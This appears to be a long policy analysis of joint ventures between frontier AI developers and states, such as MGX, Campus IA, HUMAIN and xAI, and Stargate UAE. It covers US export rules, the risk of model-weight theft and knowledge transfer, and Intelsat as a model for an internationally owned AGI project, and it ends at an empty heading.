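# Joint ventures between AI developers and states: control, knowledge transfer and exit

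## What these joint ventures are and what they must protect

A joint venture is an undertaking that two or more parties own or run together, through a shared company or by contract alone. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now enter them with foreign governments, or with investment funds those governments own. The companies need very large amounts of electricity, land and money. The governments want computing power in their own countries and a return on their investment, and many also want to learn how to build such AI systems themselves.

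Almost every joint venture involves three parties with something at stake. The developer is the company that trains the AI model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in the United States, or Mistral in France. The host state is the country where the venture's computers are located, and it often invests as well, through a state fund. The home state is the country whose law governs the developer. Even if it owns no part of the venture, it may be able to stop it through export control, the power to require a licence before anyone sends technology abroad or shows it to foreign nationals. The operator controls the site day to day, running the data centre and deciding who may enter the building or log in. The developer can do this job itself, or leave it to a company from the host state or a hired firm.

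"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To train one, a developer uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to process a huge body of text, code and images, adjusting billions or even trillions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Running the trained model, or inference, means loading the weights onto chips to answer customers' requests. Both training and inference put the weights inside the data centre, but training usually exposes more because the code, the prepared data and the people who know how to use them also have to reach the machines, in person or over a network.

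### What a partner can copy, seize or give back

A model's weights are a file that can be copied quickly. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in a little over 13 minutes. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. The original stays in place, so the owner may never notice. It helps little if the partner later returns the file, because no inspection can prove that no other copy exists.

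Methods are the training recipes, code, data preparation techniques and staff experience used to build the model. Some of this is in documents, which can be copied as easily as weights. The rest is in people's heads, and others learn it slowly by working alongside them. An engineer who learns why a training run fails keeps that knowledge after the contract ends.

If a host state seizes a hall full of computer chips, by contrast, the owner will know about it the same day. The state cannot copy the chips, and it can return them or pay for them. But chips lose value within a few years, so those returned after a long lawsuit may be worth little.

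Because nobody owns the staff, a partner can hire them away. A host state can also refuse them visas, and wherever they go, they take some of the methods with them. Customers' data is as easy to copy as model weights, but the harm falls on outsiders who never signed the venture agreement, such as a hospital or ministry whose documents passed through the model. The host state's courts may also be able to order the operator to hand the data over.

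When two carmakers end a joint venture, one can buy the other's half or they can sell the plant, and the equipment then works for one owner. Workers take some knowledge with them, but a car factory has no equivalent of a trained model's weights, a single file that contains the whole result of the most expensive step and works equally well in two places. A copy of the weights has limited value on its own because it includes no later improvements, and its holder still needs the methods to train a successor and a great many chips to serve customers at scale. The need for chips offers little protection in a shared data centre, because a host state that seizes the building also gets chips on which to run the copied model.

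### Four forms

In the loosest arrangement, a state fund buys shares in a developer. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The AI company G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched MGX in 2024, and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates chairs it. Its money no longer comes only from Abu Dhabi. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) describes a single fund of nearly $50 billion from regional sovereign funds, pension funds and other large institutions.

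Semafor gives no percentages for these holdings. For the newest one, it reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Even if MGX had supplied the entire round, it would have bought less than 7% of the company, on top of whatever it already held. A purchase like this does not move computers or model weights to the investor's country. Canada's stake in the developer Cohere is the same kind of holding, but Canada is Cohere's home state.

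A second form is a shared company that owns a data centre abroad. The leading example is Campus IA, at Fouju, near Paris. Its partners are the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral AI and Nvidia, which designs the chips. They announced the venture in May 2025 (École Polytechnique, *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture*, 2025). According to French company registry records cited in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France’s flagship sovereign data center*, MGX was the sole shareholder in June 2025 and the other three joined in December. MGX still had firm control after a further capital increase in March 2026. The partners keep their shareholders' agreement confidential.

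Mistral is both a shareholder and the first customer. It has secured 96 megawatts, with an option to grow to 200, for training and running its models from early 2028, according to ChannelNews' *Campus AI double son objectif de capacité en France à 3 GW*. Fouju, the first site, should eventually reach 1,400 megawatts, so Mistral will use about 7% to 14% of its capacity. Unusually, France is both host state and home state, while the controlling owner is a fund from a third country. French institutions keep a different kind of influence through RTE, the national high-voltage grid operator, which is co-sponsor of the project according to Campus IA's *Dossier de concertation* (2025).

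Saudi Arabia may become the next case. Its state-backed AI company HUMAIN signed a framework agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in November 2025. The two plan a network of data centres around a flagship site of at least 500 megawatts, which HUMAIN (2025) described as a platform for both training and running frontier models. The site will rely on Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). HUMAIN did not announce how ownership would be split, so the two could form a shared company or sign a contract as landlord and tenant. Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi campus planned for OpenAI's use, is a similar project. HUMAIN also invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and HUMAIN's holding has since become SpaceX shares, according to Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s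 xAI* (2026).

HUMAIN is itself a joint venture, owned 51% by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) and 49% by the state oil company Aramco. Both owners are arms of the same state, so the split is no evidence of how a foreign developer and a host state would share control. The ownership figures come from the two owners' closing statement, reprinted in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* dates the statement to 1 November. PIF's own site had announced only a non-binding term sheet for "a significant minority stake". Aramco contributes the $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets.

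In the third form, a shared company sells a developer's product in one country. SoftBank, the Japanese technology and telecoms group, and OpenAI each own half of SB OAI Japan, which they set up to sell OpenAI's systems to Japanese businesses. SoftBank is a private company, but a state fund could fill the same role without changing the design. The model's weights can stay where they are, because customers can reach the model over a network. HUMAIN and xAI plan a similar arrangement by contract, under which they will build xAI's Grok models into HUMAIN's software platform for Saudi ministries and companies.

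In the fourth form, several states jointly own a laboratory and the model it trains. CERN, on the border of Switzerland and France, has been a jointly owned laboratory for physics since the 1950s. No such laboratory exists for frontier AI, though there are proposals for one.

| Venture | Owners and shares | Date |
|---|---|---|
| MGX in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | MGX holds minority stakes; Semafor gives no percentages | Latest Anthropic purchase reported June 2026 |
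| HUMAIN | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% | Closing announced 1 November 2026 |
| HUMAIN and xAI | Site: no split announced. HUMAIN's $3 billion stake in xAI is now in SpaceX shares | Agreement November 2025; investment announced February 2026 |
| Campus IA, France | MGX in control; Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia hold the rest | Announced May 2025; partners joined December 2025 |
| SB OAI Japan | OpenAI 50%, SoftBank 50% | Announced February 2025 |

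None of these deals gives a state partner joint ownership of a frontier model's weights under its public terms, though a confidential clause could. MGX owns part of companies that own weights, but a shareholder has a claim on profits and some votes, not a right to a copy of the weights. In France, Mistral brings its models to the site as a customer. HUMAIN has its own Arabic-language model, ALLaM, but that is a Saudi product, not a foreign developer's frontier system. The Saudi agreement with xAI is the one to watch because it includes plans for training in Saudi Arabia, and HUMAIN's announcement contains no terms on who will hold the weights. Joint ownership matters much less for models whose weights anyone can download, such as some of Mistral's.

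### An invented example

The following venture is invented, because designs are easier to compare using a case whose terms are all known, and no real venture qualifies. A developer and a host state's fund set up a company, of which the developer holds 51% and the fund 49%. The company owns a 500-megawatt data centre in the host state, about the size of the flagship that HUMAIN and xAI plan. It also holds a licence to sell the use of the developer's model in that country. The developer keeps its methods and the model's weights, a one-terabyte file.

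The shared company therefore does not own the model weights, the most valuable thing in its building. To serve customers from the site, the developer has to load the weights onto machines that belong partly to the fund, in a country whose police and courts answer to the fund's owner. The licence sets out who may use the model but does not physically prevent anyone from copying the weights. The risk of copying depends a good deal on who the operator is, which the example does not specify.

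### Why the three aims conflict

The developer in such a venture wants control, which means deciding who runs the model, for what purpose, and when to switch it off. The partner wants knowledge, so that it ends the venture able to do things it could not do before. Both want an exit that leaves neither holding what belongs to the other. Public statements show the wish for knowledge. A PIF deputy governor named talent growth and the creation of intellectual property among the benefits of the HUMAIN deal. WAM's *MGX, strategic partners to expand Campus AI in France with second site* (2026) quotes the president of Campus AI, who wants every gigawatt to "compound value in France, not simply flow through it".

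Suppose the fund in the example sends fifty engineers to the site. They begin with cooling, power supply and faulty chips, and the developer loses nothing by teaching them. Then they want to adapt the model to the local language. The developer can offer a restricted tool for that, but serious work goes better with direct access to the weights. Next they ask how to train a model from scratch, which requires seeing code, data recipes and records of failed runs. At each stage, more people have access to more of the developer's work, and the weights or methods could leak in more ways, so the developer has less control even if nobody breaks a rule.

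Suppose the parties separate in the sixth year. The fund buys the developer's shares, the licence lapses, and the developer deletes its weights from the machines, but the fifty engineers stay. If they learned only about cooling, the host state has a large data centre and no model to run in it. If they learned to train models, it has the beginnings of its own developer, and there is no procedure for taking that knowledge back. The fund would say it paid for this knowledge, while the home state might call it an export that it would never have licensed.

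Control and exit also conflict. A partner that has learned little has the most to lose when the developer leaves, so before signing it will ask for a long lease, a right to buy the computers, or a veto over closing the site. Each of these makes leaving slower or more expensive. A state that has built a power station for one tenant is unlikely to accept terms that let the tenant leave overnight.

AI know-how ages quickly, so what the engineers learn in year three may matter much less by year six. But a developer cannot promise its partner lasting knowledge while assuring its home state that the same knowledge will soon be worthless. It can try to teach skills that stay useful and pose little threat. Engineers who can run a data centre and adapt a finished model to a ministry's needs may be useful for many years without being able to train a rival model, though this will not satisfy a partner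 that wants a developer of its own.

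## Hosting abroad under the developer's control, or keeping development at home

Most current deals avoid this conflict by giving the partner very little of the developer's knowledge. The host state supplies land, electricity and capital. The developer keeps the weights and methods, and either runs the machines itself or has another company from its home state run them. The home state decides whether the host may receive more chips. The Trump administration, Microsoft and OpenAI have all backed such arrangements. Critics of these arrangements accept foreign customers, and some accept foreign shareholders, but they want developers to train frontier models only in the home state.

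### Electricity and the Chinese alternative

Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to join the American power grid, and a new AI campus can wait years to connect, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The advantage of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is that it can build quickly. State-backed companies there plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. One $6.1 billion project, due in 2027, combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to deliver a steady gigawatt day and night. Another will add a gigawatt of gas-fired power specifically for data centres. The country has no large surplus today, and the five-gigawatt campus it is planning with American companies would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country now consumes.

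A site in the UAE would also give nearby customers faster answers than one in Texas. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the country, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). This proximity is a reason to run models in the Gulf, but it makes no difference to training.

The political argument for hosting abroad is about China. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called it an "unforced error" to leave other countries' demand for AI unmet, because they would turn to America's rivals. In May 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had told a Senate committee that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win the race, and that whoever got there first would be hard to displace. The same month, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries,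 its programme for building data centres with foreign governments, and presented it as an alternative to authoritarian AI.

The Emirati case partly supports them. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company at the centre of these deals, had already given up its Huawei equipment and its stake in TikTok's owner ByteDance in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Washington probably could not have obtained either concession by refusing to sell. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said "We are not hedging", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*.

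But the concessions seem to restrict G42 more than the UAE as a whole. The Chinese company Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai in October 2025, five months after the UAE struck its deal with Washington, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*. The state funds Mubadala and ADIA still invest in China, as the political economist June Park told the business news service EnterpriseAM.

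A host state's threat to buy Chinese chips is also weaker for training models than for running them. According to EnterpriseAM, no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training. Without American chips, a host state could install Chinese ones and run models whose weights anyone can download, but it would find it much harder to train a frontier model of its own. The risk that host states will turn to Chinese chips is therefore a stronger reason to sell access abroad, and perhaps to host models there, than to train models there.

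### From Microsoft's stake to Stargate UAE

Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in 2024 and gained a board seat, which Smith filled. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about the secure and responsible use of the technology. Here a company from the home state bought into one from the host state, the reverse of MGX's purchases. The stake is small beside Microsoft's other spending in the UAE. Its investments there since 2023 will reach $15.2 billion by the end of 2029, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026).

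In May 2025 the two countries' presidents attended the unveiling of the UAE-US AI Campus, a ten-square-mile site near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 is to build it and operate it with American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that both governments would tighten identity checks on users, and that the computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An Emirati bank or ministry that wants to use the campus would therefore normally rent computing from a hyperscaler or another approved provider.

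Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus and should cost about $30 billion. Khazna, a data-centre company owned by G42, is developing it. Under the plan the partners announced in May 2025, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank will also take part. The announcement gave no ownership split.

The first 200 megawatts should come online in 2026, but accounts of progress differ. Al Otaiba said in May that the first chips had arrived. In June Khaleej Times gave the third quarter as the expected completion date, while an industry report described in Al Bayan gave the fourth. The same report mentions a plan to add 250 megawatts every quarter after that, which would complete the gigawatt around the end of 2027. Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) promised 500 megawatts by the end of 2026, rather than the usual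 200. In late October The National reported that it was still unclear how far the work had come. The four gigawatts beyond Stargate UAE are still only planned. Even 200 megawatts would be a large addition to the country's working data centres, which total about 476 megawatts.

The UAE gave mostly money and political alignment in return. Besides cutting AI ties with China, it agreed to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. American approval for the chips depends on the UAE matching its own build-out with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

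In return it is getting some knowledge, mainly about using models. OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Under one, officials use OpenAI's models to check permit applications against government rules, starting with food imports. Under another, which runs for five years, OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will build AI products together for large Emirati organisations. Inception42's engineers should learn a good deal about fitting a finished model to a customer's needs, but the work doesn't require them to learn how OpenAI trained it.

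The permit system runs on chips inside the UAE, through what OpenAI calls its local inference service, so the weights of at least one OpenAI model must already be in an Emirati data centre, and it is too late to keep all OpenAI weights out of the Gulf. That model may be smaller than the company's best.

### The July 2026 export rule

The home state's main instrument is its control over chips. On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export control, moved the UAE to a list of close partners that need fewer licences (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). BIS kept the licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips but exempted a number of named recipients.

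| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods under the new exception | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None given |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None given |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
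| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence or separate approval needed | Only with approval | Not applicable |

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the American war against Iran, its investments in the United States and its own export controls. BIS did not list competition from Chinese suppliers as a reason.

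G42 and Core42 must apply for approval to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS did not define the phrase. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), American export-control lawyers and other experts said they had never seen such language. It could mean registering a company in an American state, selling a majority to American owners, or placing the most sensitive business under a separate board with American control. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held talks about selling a majority stake, but G42 has announced no deal.

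The condition also appears only in the explanatory part of the rule. Under the regulation itself, both companies' approval simply expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Under that wording, G42 could become an American company and still need BIS to act. It could also stay Emirati and keep its chips, because the Commerce Secretary has to decide on an application within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring. I think the clause does little more than set a date for renegotiation.

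An expired approval would stop new deliveries, but the rule does not provide for recalling chips already on site. A full 500-megawatt site would still be running on 7 April 2027, and its owner would feel the loss over the following years as the chips aged. OpenAI and Oracle, whose approvals have no end date, could apparently keep importing chips for Stargate UAE as long as every final recipient and user was on the approved list. The deadline therefore puts pressure on G42 but would not necessarily stop the campus.

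Becoming American would also damage G42's business. It sells "sovereign AI", computing that foreign governments can use while keeping their data under their own law, but American police with a warrant can demand data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership "would fatally compromise the core pitch". Greater home-state control over the operator leaves the host state with less of what it set out to build.

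### The case for keeping training at home

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case against Gulf training sites in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the clusters then being planned to train systems far more capable than any that existed, and he wanted them built in the United States or close democratic allies. He warned that a host government might steal the weights, perhaps to pass them to China, or seize the data centre when competition became intense and run the model itself. Even if it did neither, it might gain influence because everyone would know it could do either.

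Leverage of that kind is the hardest to deal with by contract. Suppose the host state in the example venture wants the developer to change a policy, such as by giving it access to a model the developer has held back. The state does not need to threaten anything, because the developer's managers know that a delayed visa or a safety inspection could interrupt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and no arbitrator will punish a delayed visa. Running a finished model abroad creates less of this dependence, since the developer can move customers to another site more easily than it can move a half-finished training run.

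In a July 2025 memo to staff, published by Wired, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would seek Gulf investment but still opposed large training clusters in the region. He argued that authoritarian governments that controlled part of the AI supply chain could use that control to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. Anthropic later took Gulf money when MGX co-led its $30 billion funding round in February 2026. According to EnterpriseAM, no Gulf investor holds the 5% that would require disclosure in Anthropic's October stock-market filing. Anthropic is not among the eight American companies with chip approvals for the UAE.

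Supporters of hosting abroad can point out that some states let a foreign owner run machines that the host may not inspect. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. The example is encouraging but small. Both countries belong to the European Union, and Luxembourg would gain little by looking at Estonian population records. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, called it "a big ask" for any state to host sensitive computing that it cannot see. Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware may reduce the need for trust, but they cannot stop the host government from closing the site.

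Criticism in Congress has concerned the home state as much as the host. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the July rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its national security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had made a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a business linked to President Trump's family. Another Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether that purchase influenced the chip approvals, and their party takes control of Congress in January 2027.

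They have not shown that it did. But the question matters because the whole arrangement relies on the home state to refuse a licence when the risk is too high. If officials have private reasons to approve one, the power to refuse offers less protection than it seems to. A lawmaker could share Warren's concerns and still accept training at a well-supervised site abroad.

Trump made the bluntest demand to build at home on 20 November 2026, when he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries and said of the centres that "China will take all of them", according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He also wanted the jobs to stay in America, and he singled out a planned site in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate or start date,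 and said he had not yet told his officials. His proposal has little in common with Aschenbrenner's, because he did not mention the theft of model weights and Finland is a member of NATO.

Trump's proposed tax on American companies that build data centres abroad also conflicts with his administration's own rule. If G42 met the July condition and became an American company, its campus, one of the world's largest data centres, would be the kind of project he wants to tax. If G42 stayed Emirati, the tax might not cover the campus, since G42 is the builder. Whether the tax would apply will stay unclear until the White House publishes a text.

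Four days earlier, BIS had issued a narrower rule. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies there. Such a rule lets developers build abroad but restricts who may use the chips.

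Building at home has its own difficulties. Many American communities now oppose data centres, and AP credits anger over the centres and over electricity prices with helping Democrats win in November. The Senate has passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, but new plants will still take years, and a developer that waits for them may fall behind competitors that build sooner.

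### Missiles at the data centres

Until 2026 both sides argued mainly about what the host government might do, but in March of that year a third country, Iran, damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, the country had fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had hit the Bahraini site because the site supplied intelligence to the US military. According to EnterpriseAM, Amazon announced six months later that it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones.

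The American connection that brought chips to Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi also gave Iran a reason to target the site. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named it as a possible target and included a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

A missile strike destroys equipment without giving the attacker a copy of the model's weights. If the developer also keeps the weights elsewhere, a strike on a site that only runs models destroys machines and disrupts some service. A strike during training does more damage. Developers save the state of a run at intervals, so they would lose the work since the last copy stored off site. To continue, they would then need tens of thousands of free chips somewhere else, and few companies have that many idle.

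In September Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus in response. Four unnamed sources said a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single site. Officials were considering underground halls, air defences, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first phase would go ahead at the planned site with added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the project's details under review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect costs.

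Dispersal suits running models better than training them. Each extra site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, which raises the price of running models but does not prevent it. Large training runs work best with all the chips close together, as The National noted, because the chips must constantly exchange results. If the UAE spreads its remaining four gigawatts over many small sites, the campus becomes less attractive for frontier training, whatever Washington decides. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, sees no reason for the Gulf to stop building. He points to Ukraine, which has kept its computing infrastructure running under Russian attack, though that example is more reassuring about serving customers than about training models.

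### What still divides them

Neither camp wants to give the host state a copy of the weights or teach it to train a frontier model. Both rely on export control to keep advanced chips away from Chinese developers. Foreign money is not the main dispute either, since Emirati funds already pay for data centres in the United States, and Core42 is expanding a site in New York state from 18 to 60 megawatts.

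In the example venture, those who favour hosting abroad would keep the 500-megawatt site where it is and make the developer its operator. Those who favour keeping development at home would build it in the developer's home state. The fund could still own 49% of a site there, and customers in the host state could still use the model over a network. But the fund's government would have none of the venture's computers on its own soil, and a decision in the home state could cut off its hospitals and ministries overnight. The unpredictability of American policy is already a reason for the Gulf to develop more of its own technology, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026). A strict policy of building at home could speed up that development.

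One compromise is to train at home and run finished models abroad, as OpenAI's local service in the UAE already does with finished models. This compromise keeps training code, data recipes and records of failed runs out of the host state, and means that no training run can be held up there. Someone who worries mainly about the host building its own successor model could accept it. It protects much less against theft, because the weights file on a machine that serves customers is as complete as the one on the machine that trained it.

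## A venture owned jointly by allied states

In all of these arrangements the developer and its home state make the decisions, while the partner state is a landlord, an investor or a customer. If Washington withdraws a chip approval, Abu Dhabi can negotiate but has no vote. Supporters of a second view want several allied governments to jointly own and pay for one project, including its training runs, and share the resulting models.

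*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, makes this case in the most detail. It concerns what might happen if AI keeps improving until it becomes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A state that controlled such a system alone could dominate its allies as well as its rivals, and its leader might use it to set up a dictatorship. Each co-owner would fear this and demand checks before paying. A joint project with a large lead could also stop for a few months to test a dangerous model, which is hard for a company with competitors close behind it. If countries outside the project received some of the profits, they would have less reason to steal its models or race against it.

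*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) adds a financial argument. Running a model costs more as more people use it, but training it costs the same whether one country uses it or ten. Ten states that each want a frontier model can therefore split the cost of training one.

### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

Forethought's preferred precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces it to 1960, when AT&T, the American telephone company, told regulators that it wanted to build its own satellite network. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve anyone else. The American government wanted a network that also reached developing countries, which it was trying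 to keep out of the Soviet camp. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build such a network with other nations. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of Comsat's shares and the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on bringing in Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight. In August 1964 they all signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat.

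Votes depended on expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1%, held through Comsat. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, and Forethought gives the resulting American minimum as 50.5%. (The figures do not quite fit, since a 17% cut to 60.1% leaves 49.9%. A starting share of 61% would leave 50.6%.)

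The United States could not settle everything with its majority. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the consent of minority owners (company lawyers call these reserved matters). For these, the United States needed another 12.5% of the total vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members had not agreed after 60 days on budgets, contracts, launches or the satellites themselves, the requirement fell to 8.5%. The three non-European allies could then supply the extra votes, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

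Comsat, the largest owner, also managed the system. It hired other companies, by competition, to develop the satellites. Members contributed capital and paid usage charges. In exchange they received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to all inventions and technical data. They could own their ground stations, and each country's companies could win contracts in proportion to its investment if their price and quality were competitive. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

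The allies had accepted these terms on condition that everyone would renegotiate. They expected the American lead in technology to shrink and their own bargaining position to improve. The Americans expected the same, so they tried to prolong the interim period. Talks on permanent agreements opened in February 1969, and the new terms took effect four years later. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the system the United States used, and ended Comsat's management by 1979. The United States had wanted to keep the ban on separate regional systems, but the new agreements included a procedure for setting them up.

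Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business. After the Cold War, the US government cared less about using satellites to win over developing countries, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

Intelsat therefore did what its founders wanted and held a near-monopoly for over a decade, helped by American control of rocket launches. Until 1979, Western Europe had no rocket that could carry large communications satellites to the high orbit they needed, and from 1965 a presidential order barred launches of rival communications satellites from the United States. Control over advanced chips might protect an AI project from rivals in the same way. But Intelsat's promise of free technical data would be much harder to keep for AI. A member with the drawings of a satellite still needed a factory and a rocket, whereas a member with a model's weights needs only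 chips. Armed forces also had separate satellites for their secrets, while one AI model could serve both a bank and an army.

### Forethought's 52% design

The 2026 design has nine founders. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany join them because chipmaking depends on their companies. Taiwan is just as important to chipmaking, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

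Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as contractors to develop the models, but would itself own the models, including their weights, and other intellectual property.

| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
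| All countries in good standing | 10%, half split equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries yes; companies and individuals no |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. It need not join.

A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, can decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting the values that its developers train into it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

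If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to meet the two-thirds rule. The other eight founders have 15 between them, so it would need nearly all of their votes unless non-founders supported it. But shares that companies buy carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 points would carry votes, and the American share of the vote would be 52/77, or about 67.5%, just over two thirds. If the reserved 10% carried no votes either, the American share would be 52/67, or 77.6%. The United States would fall below two thirds only if other countries bought more than one of the 23 points in the first case, or more than 11 in the second.

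In either case, until they did so, the number of founders in favour would be the only check. Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model, but Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea think it unsafe. Only five founders are in favour, one fewer than required, so the model is not deployed.

The draft treaty in the appendix omits that check. It requires two thirds of the vote share for major decisions, with no count of founders. With companies holding the 23%, the United States could deploy the model, choose the contractor, turn away new members and amend the treaty over the objections of all eight partners, because the treaty lists all of these as major decisions. The omission may be only a slip in a work-in-progress note, since the main text promises "meaningful constraints on US power", but the treaty is the text that would bind governments. Intelsat's rule was safer for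 the minority because it required the American votes plus a fixed 12.5%, so the United States needed other members' consent however large its share became.

Forethought would back the votes with shared off-switches and split keys to the weights, which are only as good as the technology behind them.

The design is much weaker on knowledge transfer. Members would receive profits, votes and the right to buy frontier chips, while other countries in good standing could use some models over a network. The draft treaty has no equivalent of Intelsat's free access to technical data, so a founder could pay for years without its engineers learning how to train a model. A small founder might also lack a seat on the board of governors, which is open to countries with more than 1% of the investment. The eight smaller founders have 15% between them, an average of 1.9% each, but if they split it in proportion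 to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well below 1%.

The treaty is interim, like Intelsat's first agreements. Members would have to replace it within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. America's allies in Intelsat won better terms because the American lead had shrunk, but AGI might widen it. Forethought itself accepted in 2025 that the United States may be less willing to promise future influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

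### Other ways to share a project

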